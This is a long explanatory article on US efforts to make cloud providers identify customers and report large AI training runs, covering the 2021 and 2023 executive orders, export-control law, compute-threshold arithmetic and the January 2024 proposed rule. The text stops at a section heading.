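# US mandates on cloud providers, from the know-your-customer proposal to the AI Diffusion Rule and after

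## Cloud renting, resellers and the two bodies of US law

Cloud computing is the renting of computing power over a network. The customer opens an account, pays by the hour or under a longer contract, and sends its work to processors in someone else's data center, without taking delivery of a machine. Since 2021 the US government has tried several times to make the companies that rent out computing power identify their customers and turn some of them away. The duty to identify customers is called know-your-customer, or KYC, a term from banking, where a bank must establish who a person is before opening an account.

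US efforts to regulate cloud providers began with executive orders in 2021 and 2023. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in January 2024, issued a different one, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and announced four months later that it would rescind the latter. A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access, meaning the use of chips in a data center over a network without taking delivery of them. These measures respond to concerns that foreign hackers rent American servers to launch attacks and that Chinese companies rent AI chips that US law forbids anyone to ship to them. The rules differ considerably in the kind of renting they cover and in their legal basis.

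### What a customer can rent

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the most basic kind of cloud service. The provider supplies processing, storage or networks, and the customer installs whatever software it likes. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system and deployment tools, and the customer brings only its own code. With software as a service (SaaS), the provider supplies a finished application. A chatbot user, for example, uses the chatbot company's computers but cannot choose what software runs on them.

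Regulators care about the difference between SaaS and IaaS because it affects what the provider can know. A SaaS company that offers an AI model chose the model and can log what people ask it, while an IaaS company rents out a machine for customers to run their own software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies renting out computing power should help to enforce AI regulation. It includes services that let customers use the hardware as they please, among them some PaaS, but leaves out ready-made models. According to the paper, an IaaS provider has billing records and basic data on how its hardware is working, and could probably learn to tell from these whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job has used. It cannot tell what the training data are, or which tests the customer ran on the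 model, without access to the customer's code and data.

An IaaS customer rents either a virtual server or a bare-metal one. A virtual server is a share of a physical machine. The provider runs a program called a hypervisor, which divides the machine among customers and keeps running beneath their servers, so the provider can measure what each customer uses and cut any of them off. A bare-metal server is a whole machine with no hypervisor. The customer gets its full speed, but the provider can see only power draw, network traffic and perhaps some readings from the hardware. In colocation, the customer owns the machines and rents space for them, with electricity, cooling and a network connection. Because the landlord rents out no computing power, colocation is an awkward fit for any rule written about IaaS.

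The largest sellers, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and in China Alibaba and Tencent. Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda rent out mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. A reseller need not own any chips. It holds an account with a provider and resells the capacity, sometimes adding local billing or technical help. The 2024 proposal confined the term "reseller" to foreign companies. GPU marketplaces such as Vast.ai are websites that match people who have idle machines with people who want to rent one briefly.

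### A hosting chain

Suppose a company in Malaysia owns a hall of 1,000 AI chips and leases all of it to a wholesaler in Singapore. The wholesaler rents 200 of the chips to a smaller firm with a website. That firm rents 64 of them, for six weeks, to a customer who signed up with a company name and an email address. This arrangement, in which hosts rent from other hosts, is called nested hosting.

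The chip owner knows the wholesaler and has a contract, bank details and probably a copy of a director's passport. It also has the machines, so it may notice that 64 of them have been running at full capacity for days. It can see the internet addresses from which someone logs in, but it does not know who that person is. The wholesaler knows the firm with the website and knows that it took 200 chips, but does not know who the user is unless the contract requires a customer list. Only the firm with the website has dealt with the user, and it has a name, an email address and payment card details. It may see nothing of the hardware beyond what its own billing software records. The user may not know whose building the chips are in.

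When cloud capacity is resold, the provider that can best observe the machines is furthest from the person using them. It can ask its own customer for identity documents. To learn about that customer's customers, it needs a contract term requiring disclosure, and to learn about the next level down, it needs its customer to have imposed and enforced the same term. Login addresses don't help much, since a user who wants to stay anonymous can connect through a rented server in a third country.

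### Emergency powers and export controls

One source of authority over this chain is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the president has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the act lets the president regulate dealings in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president can delegate this power, and has delegated it to the Commerce Department for cloud services. It applies to people and companies under US jurisdiction, chiefly US persons (citizens, residents and companies of the United States). Commerce can therefore order an American cloud company to check every foreigner who opens an account, whatever chips the company uses and even if no goods cross a border. The act gives Commerce far less power over a Malaysian company that rents to a Chinese one, and it is poorly suited to a rule about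 Americans renting to Americans.

Export control law regulates items. It is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency within Commerce, applies through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers every item in the United States and every US-origin item wherever it is. Shipping an American chip to Malaysia is an export. Sending it on from Malaysia to China is a reexport, even if everyone involved is foreign. Changing its end user or end use within Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Each of these needs a license only if another provision requires one.

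Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so a test of US origin alone could miss many of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad also comes under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. Advanced chip plants depend heavily on American tools, and the version of the rule for advanced computing chips applies to any destination. A separate test covers foreign goods with American parts. Learn Export Compliance's *Subject to the EAR* gives the usual threshold as more than 25 percent controlled US content, or more than 10 percent for goods going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria.

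Export law therefore reaches the Malaysian hall, which IEEPA mostly cannot reach, but only as a holder of certain chips. If the hall bought the chips lawfully, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs a further legal basis to object to how the owner uses them, such as a condition in the export license. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. For these exports, the buyer must screen out unauthorized remote users, and the applicant must list remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent company is in, any of eight places, including China and Russia. Such conditions apply only to chips exported under a license that contains them.

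### TPP, Country Group D:5 and knowledge

Three terms recur in the export rules. Total processing performance (TPP) is their measure of how powerful a chip is. BIS adopted it in October 2023, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after a commenter complained that the previous measure rested on the word "operations", which the industry used inconsistently. TPP counts one particular calculation, the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. AI models do little else. The formula is:

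TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes the 2 because chipmakers' data sheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the data-sheet speed. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data are excluded.

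Nvidia's H200 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. (On 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP hardly changes.) This fits the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy, which gave the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000.

Under the license instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces, an applicant adds up the TPP of all the chips in an item. The 64 H200s at the end of the hosting chain would total about 1 million, and the whole hall 15.8 million. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million, which is roughly 760 H200s.

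Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau, a Chinese territory with its own customs regime, is not on the list, so the chip rules add it by name. BIS's policy on advanced chips also covers companies located outside D:5 countries if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in one. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm therefore counts as Chinese, but a seller can apply this test only if it can identify the parent.

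Many of the duties apply only when a company has "knowledge," which means positive knowledge of a circumstance or awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the agency can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. A provider that receives a warning about a front company and leaves the message unopened could therefore be treated as having knowledge, while one that never had a reason to ask probably wouldn't be. In 2004 the bureau proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition, which would have made it easier to reach companies that ought to have known, but the text in force in August 2026 still has the older test. In a chain of resellers, that test favors companies that ask few questions, unless their failure to ask looks deliberate.

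### Why renting did not count as exporting

In October 2008 BIS received a letter about whether export rules applied to "grid and cloud computing", then a new business. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that providing computing capacity is a service and falls outside the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

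The agency also considered who exports the results of a computation when a foreign user transfers them to their home country. It reasoned that the provider is not the exporter because the user gets the main benefit. The user cannot be the "exporter" either, because the regulations reserve that word for a person in the United States, so on these facts there was no exporter.

Another of its answers is more relevant to the later rules. At the time, BIS let companies ship certain fast computers without a license on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria got no access to them, including over a network. So a control on remote use already existed. The agency kept it for individual machines but dropped it for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. This was a practical concession based on the letter's description of the technology.

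There were exceptions. A provider that sent the user controlled software or unpublished manuals was exporting them. A US person still needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Treasury sanctions might also apply. The law firm Nixon Peabody reviewed the early opinions in *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) and observed that they dealt with only a few scenarios and left the burden of compliance on the user.

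A later opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the reasoning to software. DeButts (2014) counts it as the third in the series. BIS reasoned that foreigners who run a program on an American server without downloading it send in data and get processed data back, so no software is exported, although technology might be. Foreign government users could therefore run certain encryption programs on a US server without a license.

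Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* raised the difficulty that a foreign user works with a cloud-hosted program exactly as if it sat on a local hard drive. The point is stronger for chips, because people buy chips for computation and a renter gets all of it. Unlike a buyer, a renter cannot take the chip apart, resell it or keep using it after the provider cuts the connection, but these limits matter little to a company that needs three months of training time.

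The question had mostly no practical importance while few controls applied to the chips themselves. In October 2022 BIS restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and the old opinions became a gap in the new policy, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent the same chip in Malaysia or Virginia. When the end of the AI Diffusion Rule reopened the gap, the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) noted that chips a data center had lawfully obtained could serve any purpose, including AI development for China. BIS had already said in October 2023 that it was concerned about China's use of IaaS to undermine the chip controls and was still considering how to respond. The opinions kept their full effect on renting for most of the next three years, until the rule of November 2026 narrowed that effect without withdrawing the opinions.

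## The executive orders of 2021 and 2023 and the case for enlisting cloud providers

The first US mandate on cloud providers was aimed at hackers and did not mention AI. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American IaaS companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers (Trump, 2021, *Executive Order 13984*). He relied on IEEPA and a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in April 2015.

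A foreign hacker who rents an American server can make an attack look like domestic traffic and give the server up within days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes attackers who open accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. It also describes a criminal market in stolen account logins. According to the 2021 order, hackers destroy the evidence and move to new servers before US officials can get records through legal process, and foreign resellers make it easier for them to escape detection. A White House statement issued the same day claimed that abuse of American infrastructure as a service (IaaS) had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the break-ins at the security firm FireEye and the software company SolarWinds. It gave no figures, and the claim is too sweeping to take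 literally.

### What Executive Order 13984 required

The order applies to any US person that offers an IaaS product. It includes free trials, virtual servers and bare-metal machines. For each foreign person who obtains an account, the future rules had to make the provider keep at least these records:

- name, national identification number and address
- means and source of payment, including card numbers or cryptocurrency wallet addresses
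- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which anyone used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access

The access logs could help an investigator even when the name on the account is false.

The order is less clear about resale. Commerce had to specify how to verify "any foreign person acting as a lessee or sub-lessee", but the main duty concerns a foreign person who obtains an account, defined as a formal business relationship with recorded transactions. Suppose an American company owned the hall of 1,000 chips in the Malaysian example. Its account holder would be the Singapore wholesaler, and the customer using 64 chips would be a sub-lessee. Someone apparently had to check the sub-lessee's identity, but the order doesn't specify who, or how the American company would get the information. If the American company owned the hall through a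 Malaysian subsidiary, it was unclear whether the order applied at all, because its definition of a US person mentions foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries.

Commerce could exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of lessee from the identity checks after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. It could grant an exemption because a provider already followed good security practices against abuse.

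The order also provided for two "special measures" that would let Commerce ban or restrict accounts. One applies to a foreign country where a significant number of people use American IaaS for cyberattacks, or resell it to those who do. The other applies to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before using either, Commerce had to weigh the cost to American providers and the harm to legitimate business. It could not impose them until 180 days after issuing final rules on identifying customers.

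### The 2021 questions and the dispute over identity checks

Commerce had 180 days, until July 2021, to propose the rules. In September it instead published an advance notice, a request for comments before an agency drafts a rule. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) asked whether providers knew the true users of products sold through resellers, and how much work it would be to track those users and verify their nationality. It asked whether a rule about foreigners would in practice force providers to check everyone. It also acknowledged that foreign hackers can often obtain false names and government documents, and asked whether monitoring accounts over time might work better than checks at sign-up.

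The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarizes the 21 comments the department received. Providers collected no standard set of customer data, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method, which is far less than the order's list. Most commenters expected the new duties to be a burden.

Commenters disagreed about which companies should have to comply. Many wanted a broad definition of "provider", to catch as much hacking as possible, while others wanted to spare companies that sell only PaaS or SaaS. Those who addressed foreign subsidiaries argued that including them would exceed the order. Many hoped that following a list of best practices would exempt them from the cost of compliance, but some thought any exemption would defeat the order's purpose. Commenters also complained that the special measures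 would drive foreign customers to non-American clouds. They generally supported identity checks, but some predicted that the checks would fail because hackers know how to get around them.

*Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) makes that last argument most fully. It is a draft report to the president from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives. The committee found that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse. It argued that providers cannot quickly tell a foreign customer from a domestic one, so a rule aimed at foreigners gives hackers one more reason to pose as Americans, which they can do with American internet addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The state-backed groups that worry investigators most are also the best at such disguises, and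 they can break into someone else's server instead of renting one.

People who briefed the committee added that the checks would increase demand for stolen identities and push some hackers to uncooperative hosts abroad. They also said that abusers often buy through foreign resellers, and that the requirements under discussion did not clearly cover those resellers' customers.

I find no good measurement on either side of this dispute.

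Some officials told the committee that identity checks would make threats easier to monitor, but one admitted to having no data on whether the requirement would be useful. The committee had seen no rigorous study of the options either, and its members' companies would have paid much of the cost. The committee's case is also stronger against the claim that the checks would deter attackers than against the order's other aim, which was to help investigators after an attack.

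A later episode is compatible with both views. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Amazon as saying that accounts tied to Funnull, a network that carried gambling sites, had used "fraudulent methods" to get servers and never paid for them. Stricter checks at sign-up might have stopped some of those accounts, but customers who already use fraud to open an account may well submit false documents too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of US IaaS Providers* (2025) recommended a consortium of providers to combat abuse as the alternative to checking every foreign customer.

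### What Executive Order 14110 added

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI policy on 30 October 2023. Its subsections 4.2(c) and 4.2(d) extended the 2021 scheme to AI. In a letter to Congress, Biden based both subsections on IEEPA and the same emergency over cyberattacks. This explains why they deal with large AI models only insofar as someone could use them for hacking.

Section 4.2(c) required Commerce to propose rules under which American providers would report the customer's identity and the training run whenever a foreign person used their services to train such a model. Commerce would decide which technical conditions made a model reportable. Until then, the order set a threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster of a specified size.

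A provider can estimate whether a customer is near that number from four quantities:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × seconds of use × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Heim and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. With the H100's data-sheet speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the formula gives a lower figure, about 38,000 chips. Either way, few customers could afford that many chips. The 64 chips at the end of the Malaysian chain, running for six weeks at the same utilization, would perform about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the reporting threshold, and the whole hall would need over nine years to reach it.

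The order also reached foreign resellers, through their American suppliers. Under section 4.2(c), a provider had to forbid a foreign reseller to resell its service unless the reseller reported foreign customers' large training runs to the provider, which would pass the reports to Commerce. Under section 4.2(d), the provider had to ensure that its foreign resellers verified the identity of any foreign person who opened an account. This settled part of what the term "sub-lessee" had left open, since the reseller would do the checking and the American provider would be responsible for it. Commerce combined the two orders in its January 2024 proposal, and President Trump revoked Order 14110 a year later.

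### Egan and Heim's case for a compute threshold

While the government's focus was shifting from hacking to AI, researchers were making a separate argument for KYC. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, started from a gap in the chip controls, which did not cover renting. They opposed a blanket ban on renting to Chinese companies because it would take business from American companies and encourage China to build its own supply. They also saw an advantage in renting, since a cloud provider knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off, while an exporter cannot recall a chip it has shipped.

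Their scheme would apply only above a threshold, which they suggested setting at the amount of computing used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, and expected the threshold to cover only a handful of models at first. The government would review it regularly, since better algorithms might justify lowering it, or better defenses raising it.

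Above the threshold, the checks would resemble those a bank makes on a risky corporate client. The provider would identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, look into subleasing. It would then watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose. It would report customers that matched a government high-risk profile, such as a company with unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern.

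Egan and Heim thought providers could do this without reading customers' code or data. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already have the figures to keep a running total and could set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. They also know which chips a customer has ordered and how the chips are networked, which gives some indication of whether the job is training. A customer's stated purpose is harder to confirm, because training a model and running a finished one can both use a lot of computing.

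Egan and Heim drew several of their warnings from banking. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers split their money into smaller sums, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise split a project among accounts or providers, or hide behind shell companies. They also worried about enforcement, since banks had largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. They wanted providers to share information about suspicious customers, but acknowledged that antitrust law might be an obstacle.

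They admitted other limits. A provider cannot always know in advance how much computing a customer will use, although they expected orders this large to go through a sales team. Some smaller models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and the scheme would miss them. The scheme also did not address the computing needed to run finished models at scale. If the United States acted alone, customers might move to countries with looser rules.

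### Four roles for a provider

In March 2024 Heim and Egan, with six other authors, set out a broader version of the idea. Their paper proposes four roles for compute providers and assesses how well providers could perform each with the technology then available.

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects customers' models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunistic thieves, but not against well-resourced experts |
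| Record keeper | Keeps data on customers and their use of the hardware | Highly feasible, since providers already collect much of it |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what kind of job is running and how much computing it uses | Likely feasible for very large jobs |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | Highly feasible for a whole account, not yet for one particular model |

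Verification is the hardest of these to assess. The running total gives only an upper limit, because the same number of operations could be one large training run, several small ones or a chatbot serving the public. Heim and colleagues therefore proposed that customers declare what they are doing and that providers compare the declaration with signs such as power draw and traffic between machines. They cited a study in which software used such data to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. But they cautioned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake could send an innocent customer's name to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a job, though it would then run less efficiently.

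To counter structuring, the paper proposed monitoring the rate of computing as well as the total. A developer could rent 38,000 H100s for nine days at each of ten providers and stay far below 10^26 operations at every one, but each provider would see an exceptionally large cluster in use. The paper also argued that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were set just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to evade it, and there were few such providers. This argument depends on the tenfold jumps continuing, and the paper acknowledged that technical change could weaken the link between dangerous models and large data centers.

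Verifying customers' identities remained a weak point. The paper warned that websites already claimed to use AI to make convincing photographs of false identity documents, and that forged company documents might follow. It said thorough checks should remain practical because only a few large companies would need them. Some of the most important developers were also their own cloud providers or had close financial ties to one. Google trained models in its own data centers, for example, and Anthropic was linked to Amazon. A provider in that position has a reason to help conceal a violation, so the paper suggested outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licenses for providers.

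They also wanted providers to check American developers, whose models could be just as dangerous as foreign ones. IEEPA was the wrong law for that, and they expected that Congress would have to pass a new one. They did not defend all of the 2021 order. They noted NSTAC's criticism of checks on every foreign customer, left that measure out of their analysis, and argued only for oversight of the few customers who use the most computing. Their case therefore supports a rule that goes beyond the two orders by covering Americans but applies to far fewer accounts.

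## What the 2024 proposed rule would have required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April. The proposal combined the orders of 2021 and 2023 into one set of regulations, built around the Customer Identification Program (CIP), a written procedure that each provider would follow to collect and check its customers' identities. Commerce would have added the regulations to its rules on the security of communications technology, which are separate from the EAR. According to the law firm Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the BIS office that administers those rules, created in 2021, would have enforced the new regulations. Commerce expected to give providers about a year to comply after it issued a final rule.

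The proposed rule has a preamble, which explains the agency's intentions, and a regulatory text, which is the only part that would have been legally binding. The two conflict on several points that matter to providers, including whose data they must collect and how soon they must obey an order to cut someone off.

### Which services counted

Every US person that offers an infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) product would have needed a Customer Identification Program (CIP). Commerce considered excluding small companies but decided against it because attackers could then have used those companies. American resellers would also have needed a CIP, though they could have adopted their supplier's. The proposal excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers, whose coverage had been an open question.

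The proposed rule took its definition of an IaaS product from the 2021 order. The definition covered services that supply basic computing resources on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". It set no minimum price, chip speed or contract length, so it included a single small virtual server as well as a hall full of AI chips.

In the preamble Commerce read this definition very widely. It listed three services that few people would call renting a computer:

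- content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website's files on servers close to its readers
- proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic so that the other end sees the proxy's internet address
- domain name resolution, which turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use

Commerce wanted to cover a broad range of products that hackers could use in attacks, including proxies. But the list is hard to reconcile with the definition. Someone who uses a domain name resolution service, for example, submits a name, gets back an IP address and installs no software. Commerce included such services by interpreting the definition to cover any service in which the customer contracts for access to hardware that someone else controls. Read literally, that could include much of SaaS, which some of the 2021 commenters had wanted to exempt. Commerce did exclude companies that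 only register domain names, since they provide no computing resources.

### Signing up a foreign customer

Suppose a software company in São Paulo wants a virtual server from an American provider. One founder owns 60 percent of the company, another owns 30 percent, and the chief engineer owns the remaining 10.

The provider must first work out whether the company and its owners are US persons. They are not, so it must obtain the name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and access logs that Executive Order 13984 had listed. Commerce dropped the order's remaining item, the national identification number, after reading the 2021 comments, on the ground that verifying it would be too burdensome and was not necessary to establish identity. From a company, the provider must also obtain:

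- every other name it has done business under
- the country under whose law it exists
- the places from which it will use the server
- the names of its beneficial owners

The proposed rule would require all of this before the account opens. But access logs do not exist until someone logs in, so in practice the provider would have to keep them for as long as the account lasts.

The provider must also identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own or control at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise "substantial control" over it. Both founders qualify by their shares. The chief engineer might qualify by control, but Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the proposal left "substantial control" undefined and invited comments on it. If five partners held 20 percent each, none would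 qualify by shares alone. The proposal also requires the full list of data from each foreign beneficial owner, which makes little sense for an owner who never pays a bill or logs in.

The provider would then have had to verify the customer's identity, also before opening the account, so that it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It could have used documents, other methods such as checking the details against a database, or both. It would have chosen which documents to accept and set out how it would check that they were valid. If these checks left it in doubt about a company, it would have had to look further into the people behind the account, including its signatories.

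Commerce left the method open so that providers of different sizes could fit it to their own risks, but the proposal set no minimum quality for evidence. A provider that accepted uploaded photographs of passports might well have met the standard, although Heim and colleagues soon warned that websites claimed to fake such photographs. Commerce asked for comments on whether to refer to the digital identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, which would have given providers firmer guidance.

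### Failed checks and record keeping

The proposed rule would have required each provider's Customer Identification Program to cover customers whose identity the provider couldn't verify. The program would have had to describe when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted or closely monitored use while the checks continued, and when to close an account after they failed. It would also have had to offer some redress to honest customers who failed the checks or whose details had been stolen.

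Provisional use is hard to reconcile with the requirement to verify customers before opening an account. Commerce seems to have been undecided, since it asked commenters whether providers should be able to grant access before verification. It also set no deadline for closing unverified accounts. Instead, providers would have had to tell Commerce how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified, when each had started, what they planned to do about them and when they would close them. They would also have had to explain how they would stop the same people from signing up again.

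For each foreign customer that passed identity verification, the proposed rule would have required the provider to keep the identifying information, a copy or description of the documents, the results of other checks and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy. The provider would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last accessed. It would also have had to check periodically that its information was still accurate, and customers would have had to tell it about any new beneficial owner.

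These files would mostly have stayed with the provider. Commerce would have received a description of the CIP and figures about the business, and investigators would have asked the provider for a particular customer's file. Only employees who needed the records could have seen them, but a provider could have shared information about threats with other companies. The arrangement would have been better suited to investigating attacks than preventing them, because nobody in government would have routinely looked at the customer list.

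### Why Americans would have had to answer questions too

The two executive orders gave Commerce authority over foreign customers, but a provider cannot tell which applicants are foreign without asking all of them for information. Commerce therefore proposed that providers collect data from every applicant and verify the identities of only the foreign ones.

It is unclear how much information Americans would have had to provide. Commerce wrote in the preamble that providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers, but under the proposed rule's text, the full list would have applied only to foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Providers would have collected from everyone else whatever their own procedures required to determine whether the person was American.

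Law firms emphasized different parts of the proposal in their summaries. Arnold & Porter applied the list to foreigners and concluded that providers needed no further tracking once they found that the customer and all its owners were US persons. Akin stressed that providers would have to identify the beneficial owners of every account, American or foreign. They would have to do so even on the narrower reading, because a single foreign owner with 25 percent would bring an American company's account under the rule. The account would also come under the rule if the American customer resold part of the capacity to a foreigner.

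The exemption from verification for US persons was narrower than the preamble suggests. The text exempts an account from the scheme when the provider "verifies", by documents or other methods, that the customer and all its owners are US persons. The provider must also use reasonable diligence on anyone who claims to be a US person. Americans would have avoided the access logs and the two years of record keeping, but many would probably still have had to prove who they were.

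The term "US person" covers US citizens living abroad and anyone located in the United States, including a Brazilian student renting a server from a dormitory in Boston. Industry advisers on NSTAC had warned in 2023 that hackers abroad would try to pass as US persons. The proposal did not specify what proof of US-person status a provider should accept.

### The report on AI training

The proposed rule would also have required providers to report certain large training runs directly to the government, including the customer's name. A provider would have had to file a report when it had knowledge of a transaction, by or for a foreign person, that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Transactions included proposed deals as well as completed ones, so the duty could have arisen before training began.

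The text gives four examples of the reporting duty. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays part of the investment in computing credits. It must report if it has reason to believe the foreign company will spend the credits on such a model. In a third, an American company trains a model for a foreign client. The model's specifications fall short at first, but the company must report once changes during training, or new insight into what the model can do, give it reason to think the model will qualify. The last example covers colocation. The American company must report the run even if it trains the model on equipment in someone else's building.

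The proposed regulatory text used the EAR definition of "knowledge", but in the preamble's passage on enforcement, Commerce described a violation as failing to report a transaction that a provider "knows or should know" about. That wording is closer to the reasonable-person test that BIS proposed for the EAR in 2004 but did not adopt. The difference matters for a provider that rents out tens of thousands of chips without asking what they are for.

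The proposal described the models in words, as ones that could help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, running denial-of-service attacks or spreading disinformation. It left the technical threshold to separate interpretive rules, which Commerce would have published and revised as technology changed. DWT (2024), another law firm, explained that the conditions in those rules would have been binding. US agencies can normally issue interpretive rules without public comment, so Commerce could have changed the threshold, the most important number in the scheme, fairly quickly.

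Until the Secretary of Commerce set the conditions, the 2023 order supplied a default. Under its text in the Federal Register (2023), a model had to pass 10^26 operations and also train on a cluster in a single data center with fast internal connections and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, such a cluster needs about 101,000 chips:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000

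The cluster requirement would have left a large gap, because a developer could have avoided the report by using fewer chips for longer. A customer with 40,000 H100s could pass 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilization. But the cluster's peak would be about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, or 8 × 10^19 on 8-bit numbers, which is too low for the default to have made the model reportable.

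Commerce also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. That includes fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular use, which usually takes a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model. The conditions Commerce wrote would have determined whether a provider had to report the fine-tuning of a model already over the threshold.

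The report itself would have contained the customer's identity, owners, payment details and access records, along with these facts about the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including, as far as one can tell from a garbled clause, the model of chip
- how the developer protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior
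- any security breach in the previous four years that gave someone unauthorized access to weights or source code

An IaaS provider has the first item or can estimate it. It would have to ask the customer for much of the rest, especially the history of breaches, but the proposed regulatory text did not require the customer to answer. In the preamble, Commerce mentioned only the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. Commerce estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which is plausible for the short report described in the preamble but not for the one the regulatory text would have required.

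The provider would have had 15 calendar days to file a report after the transaction, or after learning of it. It would also have had 15 days to answer follow-up questions, and 15 days to correct a report after discovering a mistake. It wouldn't have needed Commerce's permission and the customer wouldn't have had to wait, so the reporting requirement would mainly have let the government know who was training what. To stop a training run, officials would have needed some other power, such as a special measure or Commerce's existing authority to review communications technology deals.

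### Special measures as drafted

The proposal kept the 2021 order's special measures, which let Commerce ban or restrict accounts by country or by person, largely unchanged and added a procedure for using them. Commerce could start an inquiry itself or act on a referral from another agency or a provider. It would consult the Departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence, then publish an unclassified explanation. For a country, it would consider, among other things, whether the United States had a treaty for obtaining evidence there and how well that treaty worked. For a person, it would consider how much legitimate business their services supported and whether a less severe measure would be enough.

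A measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it, and Commerce would have to notify two congressional committees within ten days of a decision.

The proposed rule probably contained a drafting mistake about timing. Under its text, providers would not have had to act until 180 days after each Commerce decision to impose a measure. The 180-day delay in the 2021 order ran only once, from the final rules on identifying customers, and Commerce wrote in the proposal's preamble that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication. The 180-day clause would have given six months' notice to a hacker who can abandon a server within days. It would also have left a measure binding on providers for only 185 of its 365 days unless Commerce renewed it.

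### Trading identity checks for abuse detection

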